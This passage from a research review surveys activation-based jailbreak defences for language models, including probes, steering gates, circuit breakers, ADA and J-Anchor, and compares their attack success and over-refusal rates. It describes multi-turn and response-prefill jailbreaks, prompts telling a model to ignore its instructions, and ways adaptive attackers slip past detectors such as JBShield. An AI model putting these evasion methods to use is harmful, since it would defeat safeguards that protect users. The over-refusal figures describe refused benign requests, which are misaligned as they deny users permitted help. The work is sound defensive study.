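| AnchorRep | 0% | 58.3% | 0% | 26.2% |

With circuit breakers, Llama answered only about 5.5% of the benign prompts normally, assuming no response was counted as both garbled and refused. Judged by refusals alone, the model appears to have become much more willing to answer, because garbled responses often contain none of the phrases used to detect refusals. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 6.42 to 6.24, so a general test of usefulness would not have revealed the problem either.

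Wertheizer and colleagues retrained the rival defences, and their settings may have made the garbling worse. For example, they applied circuit breakers to layers 18 to 30, whereas Zou and colleagues had used layers 10 and 20. The 77.1% also comes from OR-Bench's hard prompts, so it doesn't measure how often everyday users would get nonsense. Zou and colleagues had tested 500 real, non-toxic requests to ChatGPT, counting very improbable text as a refusal, and found that Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

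### Conversations with several turns

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single request and answer. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states in longer conversations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They studied Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers, using five conversations that had ended in a harmful answer from the model with circuit breakers.

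For each model, the researchers trained a probe on answer tokens from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn examples. The probes correctly classified 99.7% of new single-turn tokens for the original model and 99.9% for the defended one. They then kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model read. As they included more turns, the probes tended to classify fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when the second-to-last turn was added. With the full conversation, the hidden states were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the probes classified many more of the same tokens as harmful.

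Training on harmful answers therefore doesn't stop the defence from depending on what the user writes, because an answer token's hidden state also reflects the text before it. That text includes the model's own earlier replies, and blocking their influence raised the probes' harmfulness scores for the final answer in some conversations but had much less effect in others.

Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected some difference between the two kinds of conversation other than harmfulness, and five conversations with one model family are a small sample. Their automated tests suggest that the gap matters in practice, since the same type of multi-turn attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the model with circuit breakers. However, the automated judge's ratings of what counted as a success sometimes differed from the researchers' own.

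## How a defence infers intent from the request

Most of the defences described so far have two parts. A gate g takes the request x and outputs a score, and an action A uses the score to change what the model does:

response = A(g(x), x).

In CAST, for example, the score is 0 or 1, and the action adds the refusal direction when the score is 1.

The gate and the action can fail separately. If the gate gives a high score to the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods, a forced refusal leaves the shopkeeper without an answer, while a gentler action might only make the answer more cautious. But if the gate gives a low score to the thief's scene in a novel, the defence never applies the action, so the choice of action makes no difference.

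Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *DoubtProbe* that defences which judge a prompt's meaning, or steer the model with added text, "depend on correctly recovering hidden malicious intent from the input itself". A jailbreak works by changing how a model interprets the prompt, so these defences rely on the same process that the attack manipulates. Their own defence instead looks for information lost when the request is rewritten. A language model converts the request into a structured outline, reconstructs the request from the outline alone, and checks whether anything important is missing. Harmful instructions scattered through code or symbols are often lost in this process. With Qwen2.5-72B doing the checking, this method and a direct check of the original prompt together cut the success rate of a code-based attack from 15.2% to 0.1%, and that of the JailbreakBench attacks from 29.3%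 to 10.0%.

### Two people who send the same text

A gate that reads only the message cannot separate the shopkeeper from a thief who copies the question, and reading hidden states doesn't remove this limit. The hidden state at the end of a prompt is

h = φ(x),

where φ is the fixed computation that the model's layers perform on the text. If two people send the same text, and the model has read the same text before it, φ gives the same h for both. Any gate computed from h then gives both people the same score. Random sampling may still produce two different answers, but both people have the same chance of a refusal.

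Information theory gives a more general version. If z is the user's intent, then

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The model's layers can make evidence in the text easier for a gate to use, but they cannot add evidence about the user that the text doesn't carry. Yin and colleagues prove a parallel result about their outlines. If two requests produce the same outline, no procedure that sees only the outline can reliably recover a detail on which the requests differ.

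The most that a gate can estimate is therefore p, the share of people sending this text who mean harm. Suppose that helping a harmful user costs c_h and refusing an innocent one costs c_b. Answering is the better policy when

p / (1 − p) < c_b / c_h.

If 3% of the people who send the shopkeeper's question are thieves, the left side is about 0.03. If helping a thief is 10 times as bad as refusing a shopkeeper, the right side is 0.1 and the model should answer. If it is 100 times as bad, the right side is 0.01 and the model should refuse everyone, including the 97% who are innocent. Even a gate that used the exact value of p would either help the thieves or refuse the innocent people.

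### Context, and answers that suit both people

The argument applies only when everything the model reads is the same. A system prompt might state that the service is for a retailer's security staff, or an earlier message might describe plans to rob a shop. Either changes p and can change the hidden state. Such context is most useful when an attacker cannot easily fake it, so a system prompt controlled by the operator is better evidence than a user's claim to own a shop. Context can also mislead a gate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, in the multi-turn jailbreaks they studied, the preceding conversation made a harmful answer's hidden states look benign.

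The calculation also assumes that a model must either answer fully or refuse. A model could tell both the shopkeeper and the thief which behaviour and blind spots a shop should watch, but leave out how to defeat a security tag. This would give the shopkeeper most of what they need and teach the thief little. Such a partial answer works when the innocent and harmful purposes require different details. If a locksmith and a burglar both need to know how a particular lock fails, a partial answer may satisfy neither.

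People disagree about which ambiguous requests a model should answer. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, asked 95 people about seven everyday requests that either an innocent or a malicious user might send. The survey explained the risks of answering and of refusing. Between 47% and 57% favoured answering each of the questions about signs of emotional manipulation, common scams, the methods behind a burglary in the news and the ways scammers obtain personal information. Only 23% favoured explaining how hackers had broken into a website, and 13% favoured explaining how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory. The smallest share, 9.5%, favoured giving a list of pornographic sites to a parent who wanted to block them.

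Respondents could choose only "answer", "refuse" or "unsure". The researchers point out that a preference for answering doesn't settle what the answer should include. In a separate question, 66.3% said a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. The survey is small and self-reported, so it cannot show how often such refusals occur.

Most of the jailbreaks tested on these defences differ from innocent questions because they add role-play, ciphers, strange strings or elaborate stories, which a gate can detect. The identical-text argument sets an upper limit on a gate's accuracy, but experiments are needed to measure how close real gates come to it.

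### Probes throughout the model

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that gather information from the current token and those before it. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) trained linear probes on the outputs of these heads and on other activations, covering 15 positions in every layer of an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B. At most positions, the probes classified prompts at least as accurately as specialised safety classifiers had on the same data set. The best individual heads gave the strongest signal, although the average head gave the weakest.

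The researchers also tracked the probes' scores from token to token. On harmful prompts, the heads' scores converged sharply at the template's last few tokens, just before the answer begins. They saw no similar trend on benign prompts, perhaps because those are more varied.

AISA, the resulting defence, uses the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate on validation data. Each probe is a logistic regression, like the gate in DSAS, and reads its head's output at the last token. The gate's score g(x) is the average of the 16 probabilities. If it is 0.4 or less, the model answers normally. If it is 0.85 or more, the software forces a stock refusal. Between those scores, the software shifts the next-token probabilities towards the refusal, more strongly as the score rises, so the user may still get partial help.

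Llama-3.1-8B refused 23 benign XSTest questions with a single cut-off at 0.5, compared with 14 with the graded version. The average harm score on the researchers' mixed test set rose slightly, from 1.24 to 1.30 on a scale of 1 to 5. Both versions used the same gate, so the improvement for benign users came from the action. Adding AISA to an uncensored Mistral 7B lowered its harm score on HarmBench's requests from 3.07 to 1.05.

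Averaged over 13 data sets, AISA's gate classified 89% to 92% of prompts correctly, depending on the model that supplied the activations. GPT-5-mini scored 92% on the same prompts. The gate scored only 69% to 79% on a data set that contrasts forbidden questions with benign questions on sensitive subjects, although its training data included prompts of the same kind. GPT-5-mini scored 76% on this set, so the distinction was hard for a much more capable model too.

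Song and colleagues say that models acquire an "intrinsic safety awareness" in pretraining. Their probes do detect a similar signal in ordinary, uncensored and deliberately malicious versions of Llama 3.1. But they credit half of the defence's success to their training data, which mixes nine kinds of jailbreak with difficult benign prompts. Probes trained on a different data set more than twice as large were less accurate.

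### Curved boundaries and decision trees

The probes in AISA are linear, so each divides its head's outputs with a flat boundary. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, argue that a single refusal direction misses part of the signal, and combine it with classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. Their gate works as follows:

1. At every layer, it measures how far the last token's hidden state extends along the refusal direction.
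2. Support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, each read one token at one layer. Goren and colleagues train them for the first three and last five tokens at every layer, then keep the most accurate ones.
3. A random forest, a collection of 50 small decision trees, combines all these measurements into one score.

For a 32-layer model, the system trains 256 support vector machines and keeps 16, which give the forest 48 numbers for each prompt. The system blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

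The threshold maximises

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.2.

Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the gate blocks. A low β gives more weight to precision. For example, a threshold with 95% precision and 60% recall scores 0.93, while one with 80% precision and 95% recall scores 0.80. The first threshold scores higher because it blocks fewer innocent prompts, even though it misses 40% of harmful ones.

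The table shows attack success rates for the full gate and for versions with parts removed. In MalwareGen, the attacker requests malicious code, and in PromptInject, the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

| Gate | Qwen2.5-0.5B: MalwareGen | PromptInject | Llama-3.1-8B: MalwareGen | PromptInject | Gemma-3-12B: MalwareGen | PromptInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 50% | 9% | 43% | 24% | 50% |
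| Refusal direction only | 89% | 52% | 5% | 44% | 21% | 54% |
| Curved classifiers only | 33% | 46% | 2% | 20% | 26% | 37% |
| Refusal direction and flat classifiers | 61% | 43% | 7% | 18% | 8% | 29% |
| Full AlignTree | 4% | 41% | 5% | 18% | 10% | 40% |

The refusal direction added little protection on its own. Combining it with nonlinear classifiers made a large difference on the very small Qwen model, but linear ones did better on Gemma. PromptInject still succeeded at least 40% of the time on two of the three models. AlignTree reduced the success rates of PAIR and AutoDAN to between 0% and 10%, but its forest was trained partly on other examples of both attacks.

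The benign tests used ordinary quiz questions, which the defended models rarely refused. XSTest was part of the training data, so these results can't show how the gate treats unfamiliar benign questions that sound alarming.

### Safety text used as a test

Bao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, use safety text to examine a request. The software runs the prompt through the model twice, once as the user wrote it and once with a short safety prefix in front. It averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, removes the weights on the prefix, and rescales the rest. The gate then compares the last token's attention in the two runs:

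K = sum over tokens i of q(i) log[q(i) / r(i)],

where q holds the weights without the prefix and r the weights with it.

Suppose a three-token prompt gives q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the prefix changes the weights to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), K is about 0.03. If it changes them to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), K is about 0.59. Bao and colleagues report that K tends to be small for benign prompts and large for jailbreaks.

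They divide K by H, which measures how much the prefix changes the spread of attention across the whole prompt. They report that attention in a jailbreak tends to stay fixed on a few harmful tokens, which makes H small and K/H large. The gate flags a prompt when K/H exceeds a threshold that they set for each model using 500 labelled examples.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | PADD | Prefix replaced with "####" | Benign prompts flagged by PADD |
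|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.5% | 0.4% | 22.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.8% | 1.9% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.8% | 3.0% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 44.5% | 1.9% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

The third column of results shows that the wording of the prefix matters. A meaningless prefix also disturbs attention, but it let through about twelve times as many attacks on average. Removing K raised the average attack success rate from 1.8% to 11.6%, while removing H raised it only to 3.2%. Two of the four test attacks were absent from the labelled examples, and PADD also stopped most attempts that used them. The extra run added about 0.4 seconds per prompt.

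Bao and colleagues count a prompt as adversarial only if it gets the model to produce harmful content. They therefore label a harmful request "benign" if the model would refuse it anyway. This is sensible for a defence, because such a request needs no further action. But it means that PADD learns to predict when the model will fail rather than to recognise what the user wants.

### Probes that follow the wording

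A gate can be accurate in tests without recognising harm if the harmful and benign prompts also differ in style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state in the final layer of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each classifier learned from one harmful data set and one benign one, and was more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets.

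The classifiers missed most harmful prompts from data sets they had not been trained on. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails, recognised only 29% of HarmBench's requests and 42% of AdvBench's. When it was trained on a different set of harmful questions, it recognised 7.5% and 15%. Larger models did not solve the problem. With the second training set, the classifier for the 70-billion-parameter Llama recognised fewer than 1% of the requests in either test.

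The researchers then built a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences, without using a language model. In most combinations of data sets, it was more than 95% accurate on new prompts from the same sets. High accuracy on such data therefore doesn't show that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary and phrasing.

For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A classifier that responded to harm should have labelled these rewrites benign. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their form. The table shows accuracy for classifiers trained on AdvBench's harmful prompts and Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

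| Model | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The classifiers flagged about three-quarters of the harmless rewrites but passed most of them once the phrasing changed. The subject stayed harmless, so the phrasing must have caused most of the difference. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's benign questions, which suggests that alarming words triggered them as well.

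These experiments show what the classifiers learned, but the hidden states may contain more information. AdvBench and Alpaca come from different sources and differ in style, so a classifier can separate them without detecting harm. AISA's probes, trained on more varied data, classified 89% to 95% of XSTest correctly. The two XSTest results are not directly comparable, because AISA's also counts the harmful questions, but they suggest that better training data can reduce the reliance on wording. AISA's poor results on forbidden and merely sensitive questions suggest that some of this reliance remains.

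### Position, trigger words and topic

Research on a related problem, prompt injection, shows how training can produce such shortcuts. In prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to a user message, or to material such as a web page, so that the model abandons the operator's task. This differs from persuading a model to write harmful content, so the evidence applies to jailbreaks only by analogy. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model to reject injected instructions.

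Each test changed one feature of a benign prompt. The test for position put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt, and the answers were scored separately. The table shows how often each model refused MMLU questions.

| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
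| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama's accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%. In a test with five questions, Mistral became increasingly likely to skip the later ones.

To test trigger words, Li and colleagues inserted terms that are common in attacks, such as "sudo" and "override", into harmless prompts. A single term increased false refusals by up to 50%, while random technical terms of similar length did not have this effect. Accuracy also fell by as much as 40% on benign questions about subjects missing from the defence's training data.

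The training examples explain this. If every attack in the data comes near the end of a prompt, position predicts the label as well as intent does, and a model can detect position more easily. Training rewards the correct label however the model reaches it. The position result may partly reflect the purpose of these defences, since an unexpected second instruction is often a sign of injection. That explanation doesn't apply to harmless words or unfamiliar subjects. A jailbreak gate could learn similar shortcuts if its harmful examples share a format, a vocabulary or a small set of topics.

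### Separating the goal from the framing

A gate could also try to split a request into what the user wants and how they present it. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, call these the goal G and the framing F. In their theoretical account, a model complies when

ω(F)·(r − b) > U,

where r lists the benefits of doing the task, b lists the penalties, ω(F) gives the weight that the framing places on each consideration, and U is a threshold. An attacker leaves the goal alone and changes the weights.

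Suppose a request for shoplifting instructions has two considerations, usefulness valued at 3 and harm at −5, and U is 0. In a plain request, both have a weight of 1, so the total is −2 and the model refuses. If a fictional frame reduces the weight on harm to 0.4, the total becomes 3 − 2 = 1 and the model complies, although the instructions are just as harmful.

To separate goal from framing, Farzam and colleagues built paired prompts that share one and differ in the other. The shared goal might be cheating in an online exam, and the shared framing might be advice to a close friend. A small network takes a hidden state from an unchanged model and produces two vectors, one for goal and one for framing. Training makes the goal vectors similar when two prompts share a goal, and does the same for framing. It also discourages the two vectors from pointing along the same line, and requires that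 together they contain enough information to reconstruct the original hidden state.

The researchers do not try to make the vectors completely independent, because real prompts must be coherent and some goals fit certain framings better than others. They report that the goal and framing signals are concentrated in different layers, which suggests a gate reading a single layer may capture one much better than the other.

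Farzam and colleagues' detector, FrameShield, looks for unusual framing vectors, and they report that it improves detection across several families of models. But framing alone doesn't show that a request is harmful. A novelist may ask for a harmless scene using the same fictional frame that someone else uses to ask for shoplifting instructions, so a gate would also need the goal vector to tell the two requests apart.

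### Attackers who know about the gate

JBShield, a defence from 2025, also relies on two signals, a toxic concept that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and a jailbreak concept that separates disguised harmful prompts from plain ones. If it detects both at a prompt's last token, JBShield strengthens the toxic concept in the hidden states and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model is more likely to refuse. In some of its creators' tests, no attacks succeeded.

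In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and has access to the model. Because the gate requires both signals, the attacker needs to suppress only one. Across five set-ups on Llama 3 8B, an average of 46% of these attacks got past the detector and produced harmful answers. With the full defence active, including its changes to the hidden states, the rate was between 24% and 31%. Refitting the defence with more or fewer examples did not fix the weakness.

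Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification or RTV, reads the last five tokens at three layers. At each of these 15 places, it measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction. It then compares the list of 15 values, f, with those of known harmless prompts and known harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

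Here μ is the average for one group and Σ describes how its values vary together. The distance is large if f lies far outside the group's normal spread. RTV flags a prompt only if it is far from both groups.

With a single measurement, for instance, harmless prompts might average 0.2 and plain harmful ones −0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A prompt at 0 would be four standard deviations from both averages, so RTV would flag it. A prompt at −0.22 would look like an ordinary harmful request, and RTV would leave the model to refuse it. The attacks on JBShield also fell between the two groups at one layer, then moved closer to the harmful group at a later one.

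RTV caught all 164 of the prompts made to defeat JBShield, with a threshold intended to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. To succeed, it had to move a hidden state away from refusal while keeping all 15 values close to those of a harmless prompt, and these aims usually conflicted. The test covered one model and one family of search methods, and did not include attackers who can alter the model's input vectors directly.

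RTV was weaker against attacks that read like ordinary language. It detected 72% of AutoDAN's prompts and only 58% of PAIR's, whose hidden states lie close to those of harmless prompts. JBShield detected 97% of the same AutoDAN prompts and 77% of the PAIR prompts, but it needs 30 examples of each kind of attack and assumes that the defender knows which kind to expect.

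## Defences that keep reading after the request

Most of the gates described so far learn to detect harm from the request, before the model writes anything. Some attackers interfere with the answer instead of the request, and others disguise the request so well that its purpose only becomes clear once the model starts to answer. Several defences from 2025 and 2026 therefore keep checking the model's hidden states or its text after the request ends.

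### Attacks on the start of the answer

In a response-prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that the model appears to have already agreed. The model often continues with harmful content, even though the request is not disguised.

The attacker needs a way to write into the assistant's turn. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but with a hosted model, the provider decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's service did not allow the attacks in Yeo and colleagues' 2025 tests, but *Any-Depth Alignment* tested them on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Providers may have changed what they allow since then.

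Longer openings reduce refusals further. *Any-Depth Alignment* took its openings from harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, written by a GPT model that the researchers had trained to misbehave. With a 25-token opening, the refusal rates of several models on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% with a 100-token opening. Training a model to break off harmful answers partway helps only partly. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way refused 58% of the AdvBench requests with a 500-token opening.

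### Harm that the model represents but does not refuse

An attack that fixes the opening of the reply cannot change the hidden states before that opening, so a probe at the end of the request gives the same score with and without the attack.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared such a probe with the behaviour of four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 3 when its answer had a fixed opening. The probe gave the requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.055 for benign requests. The other three models showed the same pattern. A 14-billion-parameter model resisted slightly better, but its refusal rate fell from 100% to 15%.

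The attack does not affect the probe, but the probe is less accurate on harmful requests phrased differently from its training data. It gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests phrased like that data, and only 0.49 to XSTest's harmful questions. When Kwon trained it on harmful requests from several sources, it detected more of the unfamiliar ones, but it flagged 64% of XSTest's benign questions, up from 12%. An attacker who disguises the request can also change the hidden state that the probe reads.

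### When detection is not enough

Kwon tried to make Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse again during the attack by adding a vector to its hidden states, the direction that separates harmful requests from benign ones. The test covered the fixed opening and the next 18 tokens.

| Where the software added the direction | Strength | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
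| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| First token of the answer | 1 | 9% |
| Whole stretch | 0.5 | 0% |

The correction had to come early and be strong enough. At half strength it had no effect, even though the software applied it at every position. In a related test, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 increased refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 74%, but it also increased refusals of benign ones from 12% to 28%. Adding the direction to the request as well as the answer was even less selective: the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones.

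A single direction may work poorly for this. Kwon also computed the average difference between the model's hidden states when it was refusing and when it was under attack. Adding this difference to the hidden states early in the answer restored refusal on 74% of new harmful requests, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Refusals of benign requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

In another experiment, Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the fixed opening. In a base model without safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. This suggests that the opening works mainly because language models continue text consistently, and much less because it switches off a safety mechanism. The models are small, and Kwon detected refusals by phrase matching, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

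A defence can correctly detect a harmful request and still fail because it steers the model too weakly. It can also fail if it recalculates its decision on later tokens, because the attacker's opening has already affected their hidden states. DSAS, for example, computes a new gate value for every token.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, states a general version of the second problem. A gate may intervene only when the hidden state at one layer falls outside a region that it treats as benign. An attack that keeps the hidden state inside that region never triggers the gate, however many tokens it checks. This is true almost by definition, but it is a useful warning against relying on repeated use of the same test.

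The corollary doesn't show that response prefills have this effect. The paper's first version claimed experimental evidence that they do, but in November 2026 Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported. Mitra states there that the corollary doesn't depend on those results, but its proof sketch uses them to connect the general argument to prefill attacks, so only the conditional statement remains.

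### Repeating the question partway through

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a defence of the same name (ADA) that checks the answer at regular intervals using the assistant header, the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. During safety training, refusals nearly always come straight after this header. Inserting it again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model start to refuse.

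There are two versions of the defence:

1. In the rethinking version, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives it and the answer stops. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the answer continues.
2. In the probe version, the software adds the header to a copy but generates nothing. A linear probe reads the header's hidden state and stops the answer if it detects harm.

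The researchers trained probes on about 30,000 conversations, cutting each answer off at many different points. On new conversations from the same sources, the probes classified more than 99.5% of these points correctly. The hidden states of harmful and benign conversations overlapped at the end of the request, then separated as the answer grew longer, but only at the inserted header. At the last token the model had written, they became harder to tell apart. The header seems to gather evidence that individual answer tokens don't show clearly.

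With a 500-token harmful opening, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests with no defence, 90.8% with the rethinking version and 100% with the probe version. The rethinking version needs no access to hidden states, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% with openings of the same length. It works less well on models with weaker safety training because the model still has to write the refusal.

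The probe version also reduced the average success rate of four prompt-based jailbreaks on Gemma 2 from more than 50% to 2%. Checks ran every 25 tokens, and an attack counted as blocked if any check detected it, so some harmful text could reach the user before detection. In the researchers' timing test, a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer, while ADA's probe took about 25 milliseconds.

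The probe version's reported over-refusal rate on XSTest's benign questions, 0.4%, counts only the answers that the probe flagged. The model's own refusals would add to it. Gemma 2 without a defence scored 14.0%, and the probe cannot lower that rate because it can only stop answers.

### J-Anchor

ADA makes a fresh judgement at every check. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) instead record how the model reacts to the request before the answer begins, then try to preserve that reaction. During prefill attacks, they found that signals of both harm and refusal weakened as the model read the fixed opening. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen in benign conversations, but the harm signal was still above that level.

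J-Anchor measures these signals with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a change in a hidden state affects the words the model is likely to produce later. The software uses it to turn a list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a list of harm words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", into directions at each layer. The score for a direction is

z = (c − μ) / σ,

where c is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the direction, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of c over 500 benign conversations. A score of 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the benign average.

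The defence then works in four steps:

1. **Reading.** At the header token that names the assistant, the software records a refusal score z_R and a harm score z_H. The attacker's opening comes later, so it cannot affect them.
2. **Gate.** At each of three layers, the software takes the larger of the two scores. If the average over the layers is above 0.75, it switches the defence on for the whole answer.
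3. **Target.** The software sets a target refusal score, z* = ρ × max(z_R, z_H), where ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
4. **Correction.** At each later token, the software measures the current refusal score z_t. If this is below the target, it changes the hidden state to h′ = h + ‖h‖σ(z* − z_t)u, where u is the refusal direction with length 1.

While the model reads the fixed opening, the software corrects every score below the target. Once the model is writing freely, the software intervenes only if the score is also below z_R. In practice, the software uses several refusal directions, each with its own target, and adds the corrections together.

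Suppose z_R is 1, z_H is 2 and ρ is 3, so the target is 6. If the refusal score falls to 0.5 during the opening, the gap is 5.5. With σ = 0.01 and a hidden state of length 100, the software adds 5.5 units along the refusal direction. If the score is 1.5 when the model is writing freely, the software does nothing, because 1.5 is above the original reading of 1.

This design avoids both failures described earlier. The software makes its decision before the attack and sets the size of each correction by how far the refusal signal has fallen.

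### J-Anchor compared with other defences

Yang and colleagues tested the defences on four open models with two openings, a short fixed one and a long one containing 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The HarmBench judge scored only the text after the opening. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, first for the short opening and then for the long one.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
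|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% / 90.4% | 67.7% / 90.7% | 77.3% / 91.7% | 82.7% / 92.3% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 42.8% / 87.5% | 5.8% / 67.7% | 82.8% / 91.1% | 85.6% / 93.9% |
| CAST | 53.4% / 86.9% | 36.1% / 92.7% | 74.1% / 89.5% | 59.1% / 77.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% / 89.8% | 43.1% / 90.4% | 56.9% / 85.6% | 83.1% / 93.6% |
| ADA, rethinking | 1.0% / 6.4% | 0.3% / 14.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
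| ADA, probe | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.3% | 4.8% / 8.9% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% / 0.3% | 3.8% / 11.5% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The three steering methods, which steer every request or use a gate fitted on requests, gave little protection against the long opening. AlphaSteer had no official settings for the three newer models, so Yang and colleagues chose them. Its fairest results are therefore those on Llama, where they used the official settings. On Llama, AlphaSteer stopped most attacks with a short opening and almost none with a long one. ADA and J-Anchor stopped most attacks of both kinds. On the other two sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate against J-Anchor never exceeded 5.0%.

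The ranking on benign requests depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues scored the responses with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and then with DeepSeek-Flash, a general language model. The table gives the share of XSTest's benign questions that each judge counted as refused, with WildGuard first.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
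| None | 7.6% / 6.8% | 4.0% / 2.8% | 6.0% / 4.4% | 12.0% / 9.2% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 60.8% / 60.4% | 32.8% / 32.0% | 27.6% / 24.4% | 80.0% / 77.6% |
| CAST | 6.8% / 5.6% | 4.4% / 3.2% | 6.4% / 4.0% | 16.8% / 16.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.0% / 7.2% | 2.4% / 1.6% | 46.0% / 44.0% | 17.6% / 14.4% |
| ADA, rethinking | 40.8% / 11.6% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 37.6% / 18.8% |
| ADA, probe | 8.4% / 6.8% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |
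| J-Anchor | 7.6% / 7.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% | 6.4% / 6.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |

J-Anchor refused fewer benign questions than ADA's probe version on all four models when WildGuard judged the answers, but more on all four when DeepSeek-Flash did. On OKTest, J-Anchor did better on three models under WildGuard, while ADA's probe did better on three under DeepSeek-Flash. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with ADA varies by model but don't explain why the judges differ. They may differ because ADA's probe stops an answer partway through, and DeepSeek-Flash's instructions were to count a genuine attempt to help as an answer, which could include an unfinished one.

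Unfinished answers would also explain some of the results on maths problems. With ADA's probe, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92% to 80%. J-Anchor never lowered a model's score by more than three points on either maths test. The rethinking version of ADA may look worse than it should on benign questions, because the researchers checked those answers for a broader list of refusal phrases than they used for harmful requests.

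The Jacobian lens may matter less than the rule for corrections. When Yang and colleagues replaced its directions with ordinary refusal directions, computed from average hidden states, attacks with long openings succeeded 4.5% of the time on Llama and 17.9% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.3% and 11.5% for J-Anchor. However, they chose the settings for this alternative using some of the test results. On Gemma 4, even corrections in random directions reduced the rate to 0.3%, so almost any strong disturbance seems to stop the attack on that model.

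None of the benign requests in these tests came with a fixed opening for the answer, so the results don't show how J-Anchor would treat developers who sometimes fix the first words for innocent reasons, such as to get a particular format. The defence also still depends on the request, because the gate never switches it on if a disguise keeps both scores low before the answer begins. Yang and colleagues combined fixed openings only with undisguised harmful requests, so they did not test this.

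### TERM

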